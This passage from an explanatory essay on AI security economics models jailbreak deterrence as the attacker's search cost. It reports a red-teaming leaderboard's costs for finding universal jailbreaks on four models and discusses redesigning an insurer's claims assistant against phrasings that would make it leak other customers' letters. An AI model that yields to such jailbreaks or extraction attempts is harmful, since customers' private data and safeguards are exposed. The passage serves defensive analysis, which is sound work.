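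OpenAI argues that each round of its loop makes attacks harder and more expensive. This argument doesn't depend on the loop ever ending. In the Stackelberg model, it means that each round increases the attacker's search cost, *c*. If *c* doubles, the defender needs only half the combined speed *m* × *μ* to deter an attack.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports how much these costs differed across four models, which the research group FAR.AI tested with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. The testers ran 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5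 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200.

This is good evidence that known attacks can be made expensive, and FAR.AI says the failures it found were preventable with existing engineering. But it only weakly supports the idea that repeated repair explains the difference between the models, because the four models and their safeguards differ in many ways, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 even when it announced the model's return. The search used a basic set of published techniques, so a skilled attacker with a new idea might pay much less than $14,200. Some attackers will also move to a weaker model, as FAR.AI warns.

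### When to redesign

A higher cost deters a garage only if it exceeds what the garage expects to gain, so the insurer can also reduce the gain. In the example above, a payment limit that halved the £8,000 would lower the threshold from 4 to 2. With the same slow response to incidents, the insurer would then have ten days instead of five to find and remove each weakness. The limit works against attacks that no tester has thought of, and retraining the model can't weaken it.

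The restricted search is a smaller redesign of the same kind. In the coverage result's terms, it removes a whole family of attacks at once. Before the change, testers had to look for every phrasing that might get the assistant to reveal another customer's letter. Now they have to check that one piece of code returns only the right letters, which is a much smaller task.

Redesign also has drawbacks. The assistant lost its examples of similar claims, and an assistant that could no longer make payments would lose much of its purpose. New designs also contain new mistakes, as the unnumbered letters showed, so they need the same tests and the same regression suite. The insurer can't rebuild the system after every finding, but it can set a rule for when patching individual failures is no longer enough. For instance, if three findings in a quarter have the same root cause, the rule could require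 the team to propose a design change before it writes a fourth filter.
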